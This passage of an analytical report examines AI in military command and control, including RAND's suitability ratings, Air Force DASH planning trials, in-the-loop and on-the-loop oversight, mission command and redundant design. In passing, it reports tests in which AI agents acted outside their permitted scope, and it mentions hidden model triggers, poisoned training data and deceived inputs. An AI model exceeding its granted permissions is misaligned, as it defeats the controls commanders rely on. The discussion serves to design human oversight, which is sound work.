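For each of the 36 combinations, the analyst multiplies the task's rating by the software's rating, then adds up the results. Walsh and colleagues apply this method to the master air attack plan, the daily schedule that matches aircraft to targets. They compare an optimiser, which searches for the best schedule, with a simple rule that assigns aircraft to the most important missions first until none are left. The task rates 2 for tempo. The rule rates 4 for computational efficiency and the optimiser 0, so the combination of tempo and computational efficiency gives the rule 8 points and the optimiser none. Over all 36 combinations, the rule scores 199 and the optimiser 176.

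For chess, the method gives AlphaZero, which taught itself the game, a score of 33 and alpha-beta pruning, an older search technique, a score of 85, even though AlphaZero plays better. Walsh and colleagues reply that their method is meant for real-world tasks, where people must be able to explain and verify what the software does. That is a fair answer, but the method sets no minimum standard for doing the job, so software that is easy to check can outscore software that is much better at the task. A headquarters should use the method only on candidates that have already shown they can do the work.

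The method has other limits, most of which RAND acknowledges. The ratings are expert judgements, all 36 combinations count equally, and a task's ratings may change when a commander loses the initiative. Walsh and colleagues also had only one officer rate each C2 task, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed.

### Why success at games transfers badly

Software companies have often demonstrated AI on games, so the study compares ten games and test environments, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II, with ten C2 processes. On average, the games had 30% of the ten characteristics (median 2.5), while the C2 processes had 93% (median nine).

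These percentages count any rating above 0, which is a low threshold. Counting only ratings of 2 or more, the ratings in Walsh and colleagues give 28% for games and 70% for C2, a smaller but still large gap. The gap comes mainly from scarcity of data, where games average 0.2 and C2 processes 2.9, and from what is at stake (0.1 against 2.8), rather than from complexity (1.9 against 1.8). A chess program can keep generating data by playing itself, whereas a program for personnel recovery, the search for isolated or missing troops, has only dozens of past cases to learn from.

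RAND also built software for three tasks, and a mixture of methods came out best each time.

- For the master air attack plan, the optimiser produced better plans and the rule produced them faster. Combining the two suited the task better than either alone, which the scores of 176 and 199 could not have shown because they rate each candidate separately.
- For recognising targets from the air, the team compared a program that learned by trial and error with one that also received recommendations from an expert system, a program built on specialists' knowledge. Only the second coped with sensor noise.
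- For personnel recovery, there were too many possible situations for people to work through unaided and too few past cases to train a machine. The team had people supply their knowledge and a program update the probabilities as evidence came in.

All three are small demonstrations, and the second used a scene in StarCraft II, one of the games RAND warns about. They support combining methods for these particular tasks but don't show that a combination is always safer. A combination also adds another handover where something can go wrong.

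### Measures of merit

Once a candidate system looks suitable, someone has to decide what counts as success. Walsh and colleagues use three kinds of measure. Measures of performance describe the software, such as its run time and error rate. Measures of effectiveness describe the military result, including decision quality, situational awareness, timeliness, losses and use of resources. Measures of suitability describe how practical the software is for a force to use: its reliability, upkeep, security, compatibility with other systems, and how well people can work with it.

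In practice, developers concentrate on the first kind. The team sorted 241 measures from 30 programmes run between 2014 and 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Soundness made up 44% of the performance measures and robustness 10%, although the expert panel had ranked robustness first and soundness seventh out of eight. The two people who sorted the measures disagreed widely at first and then reconciled their lists, so the exact shares are uncertain. Some of the imbalance is also to be expected, because developers usually show that a system works in a few cases before they test it in many.

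Effectiveness is harder to measure because a mission's result doesn't reliably show whether the decision behind it was good. Walsh and colleagues therefore advise against judging command and control by mission results alone, and suggest simulating how the same decision would have turned out under other conditions.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. In RAND's terms, this figure measures resource use, not decision quality.

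### What language models and agents change

RAND's account of the tasks is still accurate. Enemies still hide, data from real wars is still scarce, and commanders still have to weigh lives against objectives, whatever software they use. Tempo is the most likely exception, because it may rise if the enemy's software also gets faster.

The account of the software is more out of date, because none of the ten AI systems that the team rated is a language model or an agent. Among those ten, the systems that learn averaged 0.8 for data efficiency and 0 for assuredness, while those that don't learn averaged 3.7 and 3.3. Language models are an exception to the pattern for data efficiency. Their makers have already trained them on vast amounts of text, so a headquarters can use one on patrol reports with few examples of its own, though it still needs its own examples to test the model.

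The low rating for assuredness should stay until there is good reason to raise it. A language model will offer reasons for anything it produces, but a convincing reason is weak evidence of how the model arrived at the output, so fluent explanations alone don't justify a 4 for explainability.

RAND's ratings take account of an enemy who uses camouflage or jams sensors, but not one who attacks the AI itself. Tampering with the software comes up only later, under cybersecurity, as one measure of suitability. The method also leaves out what an agent is able to do. Two option planners could produce identical plans and earn identical scores, even if one could only write text and the other could also redirect a neighbouring division's drones. The analyst should therefore list each agent's permissions beside its ratings.

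Another weakness of RAND's method is that it matches one system to one task. Staff can use a general chatbot for almost anything, so the analyst has no particular task to rate. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025) helps with this problem. Its framework covers scope, data and human use, starting with whether the system has a well-defined scope that its users understand. CSET warns that flexible tools without clear uses or guardrails can confuse operators and lead to misuse. A headquarters that wants to apply RAND's ratings to a chatbot must first write down which jobs the chatbot may do.

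The same framework identifies limits on scope that better engineering may not remove. AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ meaningfully from their training data. Predictions about people are less dependable than those based on physical laws because there are no accurate models of human behaviour. Some questions, such as what the enemy will do, are inherently uncertain. CSET lists biased data and the pitfalls of automation among the dangers and calls for robust training.

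### Sorting reports and proposing courses of action

The headquarters on the river uses AI to sort reports and to propose courses of action. The ratings below for sorting are invented for the example. The ratings for proposing courses of action are the ones an officer gave Walsh and colleagues for the US Army's Military Decision Making Process, which is the closest match among RAND's ten tasks.

| Characteristic | Sorting reports | Proposing courses of action |
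|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | 3 | 1 |
| Rate of environment change | 3 | 3 |
| Problem complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Reducibility | 1 | 3 |
| Data availability | 1 | 3 |
| Clutter and noise | 3 | 3 |
| Stochasticity of outcomes | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity of goals | 1 | 2 |
| Incompleteness of information | 2 | 2 |
| Operational risks and benefits | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the headquarters is considering a neural network for both tasks and uses RAND's ratings for one of the networks in the study. The network scores 100 for sorting and 112 for courses of action. The second score is higher because harder tasks have higher ratings, which raise every product in the sum, not because the network is better at that task. As a share of the highest possible score for each task, the results are nearly equal, at 36% and 34%.

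The answers differ because of what the staff can do about the network's weaknesses. The network rates 0 for assuredness and 1 for robustness, which is poor for either task. RAND allows for a conditional match, in which software suits a task if somebody closes a specific gap.

The staff can close much of the gap for sorting. Officers can say whether a report was urgent, old reports provide test cases, and each report can be judged more or less by itself. The staff can read 40 reports an hour and the sorter sends them 20, so they have time to open 20 of the 100 it files away each hour. After a day they will have read 480 filed reports and will know roughly how often the sorter files away an important one. If the enemy starts using civilian vans, the kind of changed context CSET warns about, the staff have a fair chance of noticing. The sorter is a reasonable use of AI as long as those checks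 continue.

No such check exists for courses of action. The commander carries out one option and never learns how the others would have gone. Past cases help little because staffs neither standardise nor routinely record the products of the Army's planning process. The quality of an option also depends on what the enemy does next. More training data might improve the planner, but staffs would still have no correct answers to check its options against.

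That is a reason to divide the task before giving any of it to software, and RAND suggests giving AI only the suitable parts. A program can check every option for things that staff can verify, such as whether a battalion has the fuel to reach the northern crossing by dawn, or whether two units need the same road at the same hour. The planners should write down what they assume about the enemy and draft at least some options themselves before they see the program's. A suitability rating can't determine who has the authority to approve an option.

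### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on this sort of planning in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. The first round, in April 2025, was mainly a workshop. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes a two-week event in Las Vegas where serving operators worked with software developers from industry and the Air Force on tools for fast-moving battle management.

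*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the second round, in July, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force says the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development.

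That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review them all, which illustrates Rosen and Anderson-Samways's argument that people under time pressure find it hard to verify such recommendations independently. A commander would need software to discard most of the options, which adds another AI component to the chain.

Many of the discarded options would be invalid anyway. According to the Air Force's press release, a single change to the algorithm in one case would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The 70% figure comes from testing, and the higher one is an estimate. In a batch of 300 options, 90 would be invalid before the change and fewer than 30 after it. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports hallucinations, meaning false output that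 looks plausible, and contrasts one conference speaker's measured account with the more enthusiastic press release.

The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third round, in September, people and machines drew up courses of action involving several services and domains.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
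| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best system |

This is the best evidence so far that software can propose workable plans. The options accounted for fuel, timing, routes, risk and the mix of forces. A person can check whether a plan works on several of these points, so the result is consistent with the case for giving AI those parts of the job.

The comparison favors the machines, though, because it sets the best of several AI tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario, which may partly explain the 48%. Experienced joint planners might have done much better. The reported speeds also differ slightly. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, says the machines were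 up to 90% faster than traditional methods, but going from 19 minutes to under one would be a reduction of about 95%.

Ohlund's statement gives the 97% figure without identifying the judges, which matters because whether a plan is "tactically valid" is a matter of opinion. Assessors who knew which options came from a machine, or who had helped build it, could easily have scored those options more generously or more harshly. The figures would be more convincing if outside officers had scored a mix of human and machine plans without knowing which was which.

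Of RAND's measures, the DASH figures cover timeliness, the number of options and soundness, but again not robustness. A plan that is valid for the situation described to the planner can be useless in the real one. In the earlier example, there was a 20% chance that the reported enemy column did not exist, so even if 97% of the planner's options were valid, on average only about 78% would be both valid and aimed at a real enemy. Human planners working from the same false report would have the same problem, but one of them might have spoken to the patrol that saw farm lorries.

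A trial in which nobody attacks the AI cannot show how often an enemy could produce that false picture on purpose, whether the model contains a hidden trigger, or how quickly the staff would notice either. The 3% of bad options in such a trial also does not predict the share under attack, because an enemy may be able to choose when the failures happen.

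## Dividing authority between people and machines, and between headquarters and subordinates

Even when software suits its task, a force has to settle in advance what the software may do without a person's approval. It also has to settle what subordinates may do without their commander's approval, and who may make decisions when the software or the radio link to headquarters fails. If it gives too much authority to one machine or one headquarters, a single failure can leave nobody able to decide.

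### In the loop, on the loop, and limits set in advance

A person can approve each action a machine takes (in the loop), supervise the machine as it acts (on the loop), or set limits beforehand and let it act alone within them. The limits might be an area, a list of permitted actions and an expiry time.

| Arrangement | Time it needs | Reversibility | Stakes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Enough for a person to understand and answer every request | Works for actions that nobody can undo | High |
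| On the loop | Enough to notice, understand and stop a mistake before it does harm | The action must stay reversible for that long | Moderate |
| Limits set in advance | None at the moment of action | Any harm must be easy to repair, because nobody may be watching | Low, unless the limits are very tight |

The time needed to review requests is easy to underestimate. An officer who needs two minutes to judge each request can handle 30 an hour. If 40 arrive in an hour, either a queue builds up or the officer spends less time on each.

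Whether a supervisor can correct an agent's mistake in time depends partly on how often they check. Suppose the river headquarters lets an agent move its drones, and a wrong move opens a gap in coverage after 12 minutes. The supervisor looks at the screen every ten minutes, needs three minutes to understand what has happened and takes one minute to reverse it. In the worst case, the correction comes 14 minutes after the mistake, too late to prevent the gap. If mistakes occur at random moments, the supervisor prevents the gap 80% of the time. Looking every five minutes cuts the worst case to nine minutes, so the supervisor always prevents the gap, provided they recognise the mistake.

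An incoming missile doesn't fit the table, because the stakes are high and there may be only seconds to respond. The best available option is probably to limit the system very tightly, for example by letting it fire only at objects flying towards the headquarters at missile speed, and to have a person able to switch it off.

### What the current rules require

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch objects in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that neither version makes clear what "appropriate" means.

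The directive doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. Human Rights Watch complains that it lets the United States keep developing them, provided the work follows existing law, departmental procedures and ethical principles.

It also covers only weapon systems, so software that hides a report while sorting or ranks options for a plan probably falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring in much of that software.

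The text may soon change, if it hasn't already. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. Three days after the memorandum, Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on design and safety requirements for such weapons.

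Pentagon planning is moving towards letting machines initiate more actions. In January 2026 the department announced that it would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". In April it revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish the text. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems. The chapter also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them.

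A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. But in the doctrine, "in the loop" describes a system in which a person initiates actions, and the official's statement doesn't make clear whether the person does that or approves actions a machine has started. The statement also covers only "critical" decisions, so others may be made with nobody in the loop.

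The department's safeguards are mostly voluntary. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The reviewers surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, and a person can't be on the loop without such monitoring. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample.

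The review's director pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, which has less force than a department instruction. The Pentagon office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), Britain and the United States are among the countries whose policies on responsible AI generally call for systems to be "governable", meaning that people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

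Hepworth and colleagues also draw on earlier reviews of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, to explain what a real power to intervene requires. The operator needs training and clear information, and must be able to change the system's settings, deactivate it or stop a particular attack, with enough time to understand the situation first. The system must be well tested and predictable, and somebody must be accountable for it throughout its life.

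An off switch meets only part of this need. At the river, the switch must work even if the agent ignores instructions, so it should cut the agent's access to other systems instead of sending a stop command. It should also stop the option planner without stopping the report sorter. Otherwise the watch officers will hesitate to use it, because switching off one suspect component would leave them with 120 unsorted reports an hour.

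### Why approval at the last step may come too late

An officer with plenty of time and a working switch may still have little left to decide. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that by the time an AI system requests approval for a strike, it may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that narrow the person's choice. Requiring approval at every earlier step would remove this problem, but it would also remove most of the speed that makes AI attractive.

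The river headquarters shows why they are right. The planner offers three options, all of which send the reserve north. The commander may reject all of them, so a person is formally in control. But the commander lost the option of defending the southern crossing earlier, when the sorter filed a report and the planner adopted an assumption about the enemy, and nobody approved either step. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), from the Army War College, similarly argues that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking across a network of people and machines instead of only making the existing process faster.

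Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software. They describe an agent's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components, A(f), where f is how often a component changes. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component, so the system's actual behaviour is S(f) = W(f) × A(f). For instance, if the aim of holding the river had a weight of 1 and minute-by-minute changes of route had a weight of 0.3, the aim would keep its full strength and the route changes would be reduced to 30% of theirs.

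The filter could stop an agent from overreacting, but not from steadily pursuing the wrong aim, because a steady aim is a slow component and the filter preserves those. The false enemy column from the earlier example would pass through for the same reason. Annett and Giordano's remedy is much weaker than their diagnosis. They don't explain how a staff would turn an order such as "delay the enemy until Thursday" into weights, and they report no tests.

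Under "meaningful human command", a commander decides in advance what an autonomous system may do. Hepworth and colleagues trace the term to a 2023 paper by the philosopher Kate Devitt, who proposed advance control directives. A commander would use these to write down which actions the system may take in a range of situations. They resemble advance care directives, in which patients record what doctors may do if the patient can no longer be asked. Hepworth and colleagues go further and would treat the machine much like a subordinate who receives the commander's purpose and limits and chooses how to act within them.

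They have a good practical reason. Direct human control of a remote machine needs a continuous, high-capacity link, which an enemy will try to jam. A machine with prior instructions can keep operating without that link. But they overstate the contrast with human control, which they define as supervision that need not amount to remote piloting.

There is a larger problem in their comparison of machines with the principles that armies expect human subordinates to meet.

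| Principle | Does it apply to machines? |
|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no |
| Mission orders | Yes and no |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no |
| Risk acceptance | Yes |
| Competence | Yes |

It is doubtful that machines can meet most of the principles that make it safe to leave a subordinate alone. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that a machine is more likely to misread its instructions and exceed its bounds in complex settings. The "Yes" rating for risk acceptance also seems generous, because a machine that can estimate a risk still can't be held responsible for the consequences of taking it.

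Recent tests by the AI Security Institute support this. Agents acted outside their permitted scope even when they had everything they needed to stay within it. Devitt's written directive is therefore the useful part of the proposal, so long as something other than the agent enforces it. For example, if the planner agent may move only the headquarters' own drones, it should not have a password for the neighbouring division's schedule.

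A directive still won't restore the southern option, because it only limits what the machine does and can't make it add an option it left out. To get that option back, the commander has to make some choices before the software starts, such as naming both crossings as possible enemy objectives and requiring at least one option for each. This takes a few minutes at the start, and the commander doesn't have to approve every step.

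### How far to centralise

Armies have long faced the same problem with human subordinates. Under mission command, the commander states the aim and the limits, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its overarching command philosophy. Under the US Army's definition, quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, decentralised execution should also be "appropriate to the situation".

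Mission command depends on preparation before units lose contact with headquarters. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) describes planning in Marine Corps doctrine as a way to build shared understanding across levels of command before execution begins. To act sensibly without new orders, a battalion commander needs to know why a particular bridge matters, for example, as well as which tasks to carry out.

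AI could make delegation look unnecessary. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, examines this possibility. It divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It concludes, in what it calls a preliminary assessment, that US forces should use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Its argument on command can be reconstructed in five steps.

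1. Human brainpower has limited how much one headquarters can take in and direct. AI could remove that limit, which makes central command more attractive.
2. A central headquarters needs reports to reach it and orders to get out, and an enemy will attack those links.
3. Bringing data and authority together in one place gives a cyber attacker a more valuable target.
4. Deception still works, so a central picture can be false however many reports go into it.
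5. Subordinates therefore need the authority and the ability to act without the centre.

So far, AI has mostly moved the bottleneck of human brainpower rather than removing it. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, programs produced far more options than a commander could compare. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a study that assumes AI will remove the bottleneck and asks what happens then.

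Subordinate headquarters can use the tools too. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for smaller staffs equipped with AI, partly because large central staffs are vulnerable to cyber, electronic and long-range attacks. The centre still has the advantage of being able to weigh competing demands. If the battalions at both crossings ask for the only reserve, neither can judge which needs it more.

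The second step has good support, though much of it consists of military planners' expectations. Kikuchi's *Mission Command in Networked Forces* explains that the US Navy and Air Force adopted mission command partly because they expect China, and to a lesser degree Russia, to disrupt American command in a war.

How much this matters depends on how often the link works and how much better headquarters' decisions are than its subordinates'. Suppose the battalion at the northern crossing has 20 minutes to decide whether to destroy the bridge. Headquarters, which sees the whole river, gets such decisions right 90% of the time, and the battalion commander gets them right 75% of the time. If only headquarters may decide and the link is down, no order arrives, which counts here as a failure.

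| Chance that the link works | Only headquarters may decide | Battalion always decides | Headquarters decides if reachable, otherwise battalion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 75% | 88.5% |
| 80% | 72% | 75% | 87% |
| 50% | 45% | 75% | 82.5% |

Purely central command beats purely local command only if the link works more than 83% of the time. The conditional rule does better than both in every row. The relevant figure is the chance that the link works during an attack, when the enemy will jam it, rather than the average over a quiet month. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the battalion commander has practised making the decision and knows when to take over.

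The third step is only partly right. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes a US general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", and Russia has lost several generals to precision strikes there. That supports using smaller headquarters to survive missile strikes, but it doesn't show that they are safer from hackers. Spreading headquarters out also gives a cyber attacker more devices to try. If every battalion runs the same model from the same supplier, one compromise can still reach all of them.

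The risk of deception is another reason to let subordinates decide for themselves, even when headquarters is more accurate on average. Suppose four battalions along a river each face a decision. If they all follow headquarters' picture, which is wrong 10% of the time, an average of 0.4 of the four decisions will be wrong. If each battalion decides for itself and is wrong 25% of the time, the average rises to one. But all four are wrong together 10% of the time when they follow headquarters, and only 0.4% of the time when they decide for themselves and their errors are independent. A commander might reasonably accept more small mistakes to reduce the risk of losing the whole river at once. This advantage disappears if the battalions base their decisions on the same false reports.

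The RAND team's preference for mission command is therefore justified for decisions that are urgent and mostly local, but less so for decisions about shared resources such as the reserve. The evidence supports a rule for moving between central and local command. This fits the UK Ministry of Defence's call for dispersed headquarters and for people who know when to use each approach. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* also favours deliberately varying between the two.

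Dispersing a headquarters doesn't by itself delegate authority. A general who splits the staff between five farmhouses and still makes every decision is harder to kill, but depends even more on the communication links between the farmhouses.

### Decisions that should stay central

Some local mistakes have consequences far beyond the river. Suppose a neutral country's border runs close to the northern crossing, and a battalion sees what looks like enemy artillery on the other side. If a mistaken strike would be 100 times as bad as a missed opportunity, no one should fire unless they are more than 99% sure. Neither a commander who is right 75% of the time nor a headquarters that is right 90% of the time should have the authority to order that strike.

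A lost link also does less harm here, because the battalion gives up an opportunity by waiting but doesn't start a wider war. The case for central control is strongest for nuclear weapons, because nobody can undo their use. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* lists AI's effects on escalation and the stability of nuclear deterrence among the risks governments need to consider.

Central control gives an enemy a reason to cut the link to headquarters if it knows that subordinates won't act without one, and leaders who rely on one warning system can be misled by a single false alarm. Decisions kept under central control therefore need the best-protected links and a second, separate source of warning. The links can be simple, because an authorisation is a short message and doesn't require a live picture of the battlefield.

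China's armed forces face the same trade-off. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (2026) finds that some Chinese military researchers favour mission command to handle the growing demands of war, while Beijing prefers central political control. In a newsletter about the study, RAND warns that adopting mission command could lead to more aggressive and uncoordinated behaviour in a crisis.

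The study draws on Chinese military writings, so it is better evidence of a debate than of how units would behave. The danger would probably be greatest during the change, when officers had new freedom and little practice using it. Western armies could face the same danger, since a battalion that is cut off and under fire may also misjudge what will escalate a conflict.

### Who decides at the river

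The headquarters can now write down who decides what when conditions are normal, degraded or cut off. Conditions are normal when the links work and the AI components pass their checks. They are degraded when messages go unanswered for five minutes, or when the staff have reason to distrust a component. A battalion is cut off after 15 minutes without contact. It must measure that time on its own clock, because the headquarters can't reach it to say that contact has been lost.

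| Decision | Normal | Degraded | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reports officers read | AI sorts; officers sample what it files away | Officers read reports from the crossings themselves; AI sorts the rest only if it is not the suspect component | Each battalion reads its own |
| Moving a battalion's own drones | Agent, within a set area, with an officer on the loop | Battalion officer approves each move | Battalion commander, without the agent |
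| Using a neighbouring division's drone | Headquarters asks the neighbour; the agent has no access | Same | Battalion asks the neighbour directly, if it can |
| Destroying the northern bridge | Headquarters | Headquarters, if it answers within ten minutes; otherwise the battalion commander | Battalion commander, within the stated aim and limits |
| Committing the reserve | Headquarters | Headquarters, after an officer checks the original reports | Reserve commander, on conditions that headquarters wrote beforehand |
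| Firing across the neutral border | National leaders | National leaders | Nobody |

The "normal" column needs the most cautious rules for AI, although it describes the best conditions. If a component degrades silently, the headquarters will keep following those rules while the component produces bad output. The table therefore allows no AI component to take an irreversible step, even under normal conditions. Officers might still act on a bad recommendation without catching the error, which is a separate problem.

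The rules in the "cut off" column have to allow for an enemy who cuts the link deliberately. Fifteen minutes of jamming is enough to give the battalion commander authority over the bridge. That is tolerable because the commander knows the bridge and the purpose of holding it, but it would not be at the border, where an enemy might jam the link to provoke a rash strike.

The headquarters must also plan for the link's return. Suppose the battalion commander has ordered the bridge's destruction, and an older message arrives telling the battalion to keep it open for a counter-attack. The commander can't tell from the message alone whether the headquarters knows what has happened since. A simple rule would leave authority with the battalion until it has reported its actions and the headquarters has acknowledged them. Each order should also carry the time it was written, so that the battalion can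 recognise an outdated one.

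## Building the chain so that one component cannot bring it down

The rules about who decides at the river only help if the rest of the decision chain keeps running when one part fails. RAND considers software robust if it copes or gets worse gradually when something unexpected happens, and the same test suits a whole headquarters. If the sorter crashes, the staff should still be able to decide, though more slowly and with fewer reports.

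Seven design measures help with this. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each one does against the five failure cases.

| Measure | Loss | Silent degradation | Deceived inputs | Compromise | Agent exceeding its orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: a spare copy of a component | Much | None | None | None | None |
| Diversity: a second component that works differently | Much | Some | Some | Some | Little |
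| Modularity: components that staff can replace one at a time | Some | Some | None | Some | Some |
| Short and alternative network paths | Much | None | None | Little | None |
| Local processing | Much | None | None | Little | None |
| Zero-trust access: a check on every request | None | None | Little | Some | Much |
| No action on a model's output alone | None | Some | Some | Some | Much |

This design is weakest against deceptive inputs. If a decoy fools a drone operator, the false report travels over every route with the right passwords, and the spare sorter receives it too. Making the second component different helps only if it uses a different kind of report, such as the patrol's.

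### What a second sorter adds

Suppose the headquarters runs two sorters, and 5% of the time each would fail to pass an urgent report to an officer. If the failures are independent, both sorters fail together 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year, compared with 438 hours for one sorter.

Two programs in the same headquarters rarely fail independently, because they may share a generator or an operating system, or misread the same abbreviation. Suppose each sorter fails 5% of the time and a fifth of those failures have a shared cause. The shared cause then stops both sorters 1% of the time. Each also fails separately 4% of the time, so separate failures coincide 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time. In total, both sorters are out at once about 1.16% of the time, or 102 hours a year.

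| Arrangement | Chance that every sorter fails |
|---|---|
| One sorter | 5% |
| Two sorters, independent failures | 0.25% |
| Two sorters, a fifth of failures shared | 1.16% |
| Three sorters, a fifth of failures shared | 1.01% |
| Two sorters, a tenth of failures shared | 0.70% |

Adding a third sorter hardly helps, because a failure with a shared cause stops all three. Halving the shared failures would help more, and may only require a second generator.

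This arithmetic fails if an attacker compromises a supplier that both sorters share. The attacker can then make both fail on the night of the crossing, so the second sorter adds no protection. Two products with different brand names may contain the same firm's language model, so the buyer has to ask what is inside each one.

### Making the second component different

A machine-learning sorter may be best paired with a short list of fixed rules, such as one that sends any report mentioning boats, bridging equipment or a crossing to an officer. The list is crude and will miss a lot, but nobody can corrupt it by poisoning training data, and an officer can read all of it in a minute.

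The staff also need a rule for disagreements. For sorting, the safe one is that an officer reads any report that either sorter picks. If each sorter picks 20 reports an hour and they agree on 12, the officers have 28 to read. They can read 40, so they have time to check 12 of the filed reports each hour, down from 20 with one sorter. The second sorter therefore leaves less time for the sampling that catches silent degradation, and the headquarters has to decide which it needs more. Two summarisers would give an officer two pages to read instead of one, but where the pages conflict, the officer knows which original reports to open.

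Diversity also costs money, requires more training, and gives an intruder more ways in. If each supplier has a 2% chance a year of a breach that exposes the headquarters' reports, using two raises the chance to about 4%. For secret material, a better sorter may not justify the added risk.

Older tools can easily provide diversity because they share so little with the new ones. Lucas and colleagues want defence to phase out legacy systems quickly but gracefully, which is reasonable, since old systems cost money and tie up staff. A headquarters should still decide what will back up the new tool before it switches the old one off.

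### Network paths and local processing

A report from the northern crossing may pass through several relays before it reaches headquarters, and an enemy can jam or destroy any of them. If each relay works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a path with four relays works 81% of the time and a path with two works 90%. With two separate two-relay paths, the chance that at least one works is 99%. The chance is lower if both paths use radio in the same band, because one jammer could block both. Pairing a radio link with a field telephone cable is better than using two radio links, but soldiers must lay and guard the cable. Every extra transmitter also gives the enemy another signal to locate.

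Military planners take this idea further with the kill web, a network in which any suitable sensor can pass information to any suitable unit. A gun battery that would have to stop firing in a traditional kill chain when it lost its one assigned drone can use another drone in a web. The UK Ministry of Defence expects cheap drones and longer-range precision weapons to shorten the time an enemy needs to find and strike a target. If that happens, a headquarters will have less time to repair a broken path and more reason to have a second one ready.

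In a web where every unit connects directly to every other, 5 units need 10 links and 20 units need 190. Somebody has to secure each link, and a false report can spread along all of them. A force would do better to connect the units that are likely to need each other and leave out most of the other links.

Local processing means running the software where the staff work instead of in a distant data centre. A battalion with a small sorter on its own computer can keep sorting when its link to headquarters fails. Iran's attacks on commercial data centres in the Gulf are a good reason to do this. The battalion's computer will probably run a weaker model, though, and it needs fuel and spare parts. An enemy may capture it, and it may miss updates while cut off. Twelve identical local sorters also have the same faults, so they provide redundancy but not diversity.

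### Whether a shared data foundation is a new single point of failure

The ministry has good reason to want British C2 to rest on a common digital foundation, since it finds existing systems poorly networked and hard for outsiders to understand. Without shared data, staff retype one another's reports, and two headquarters can fight from different maps.

But if both sorters get their reports from one data service, they both stop when it stops. Suppose the service is down 2% of the time. With one sorter, an urgent report fails to get through 6.9% of the time. Adding a second sorter that shares a fifth of its failures with the first cuts this to 3.1%. The data service causes nearly two-thirds of the remaining failures, and adding more sorters will not prevent those.

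Whether the foundation is a single point of failure therefore depends on what the units share. Units can keep using shared formats, such as one way of writing a position and a time, when one computer fails, but if they share a data store or a login service, they all lose it when it fails. The safer design shares the formats widely and keeps several copies of the data. Each battalion would hold its own original reports and a recent copy of the common picture, marked with the time of its last update.

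After six hours of jamming, two battalions' copies may differ, and somebody has to reconcile them. That is still better than having no map, but a shared foundation needs a way to send corrections to every copy and confirm that they arrived.

### Zero trust and the Army's 2025 memo

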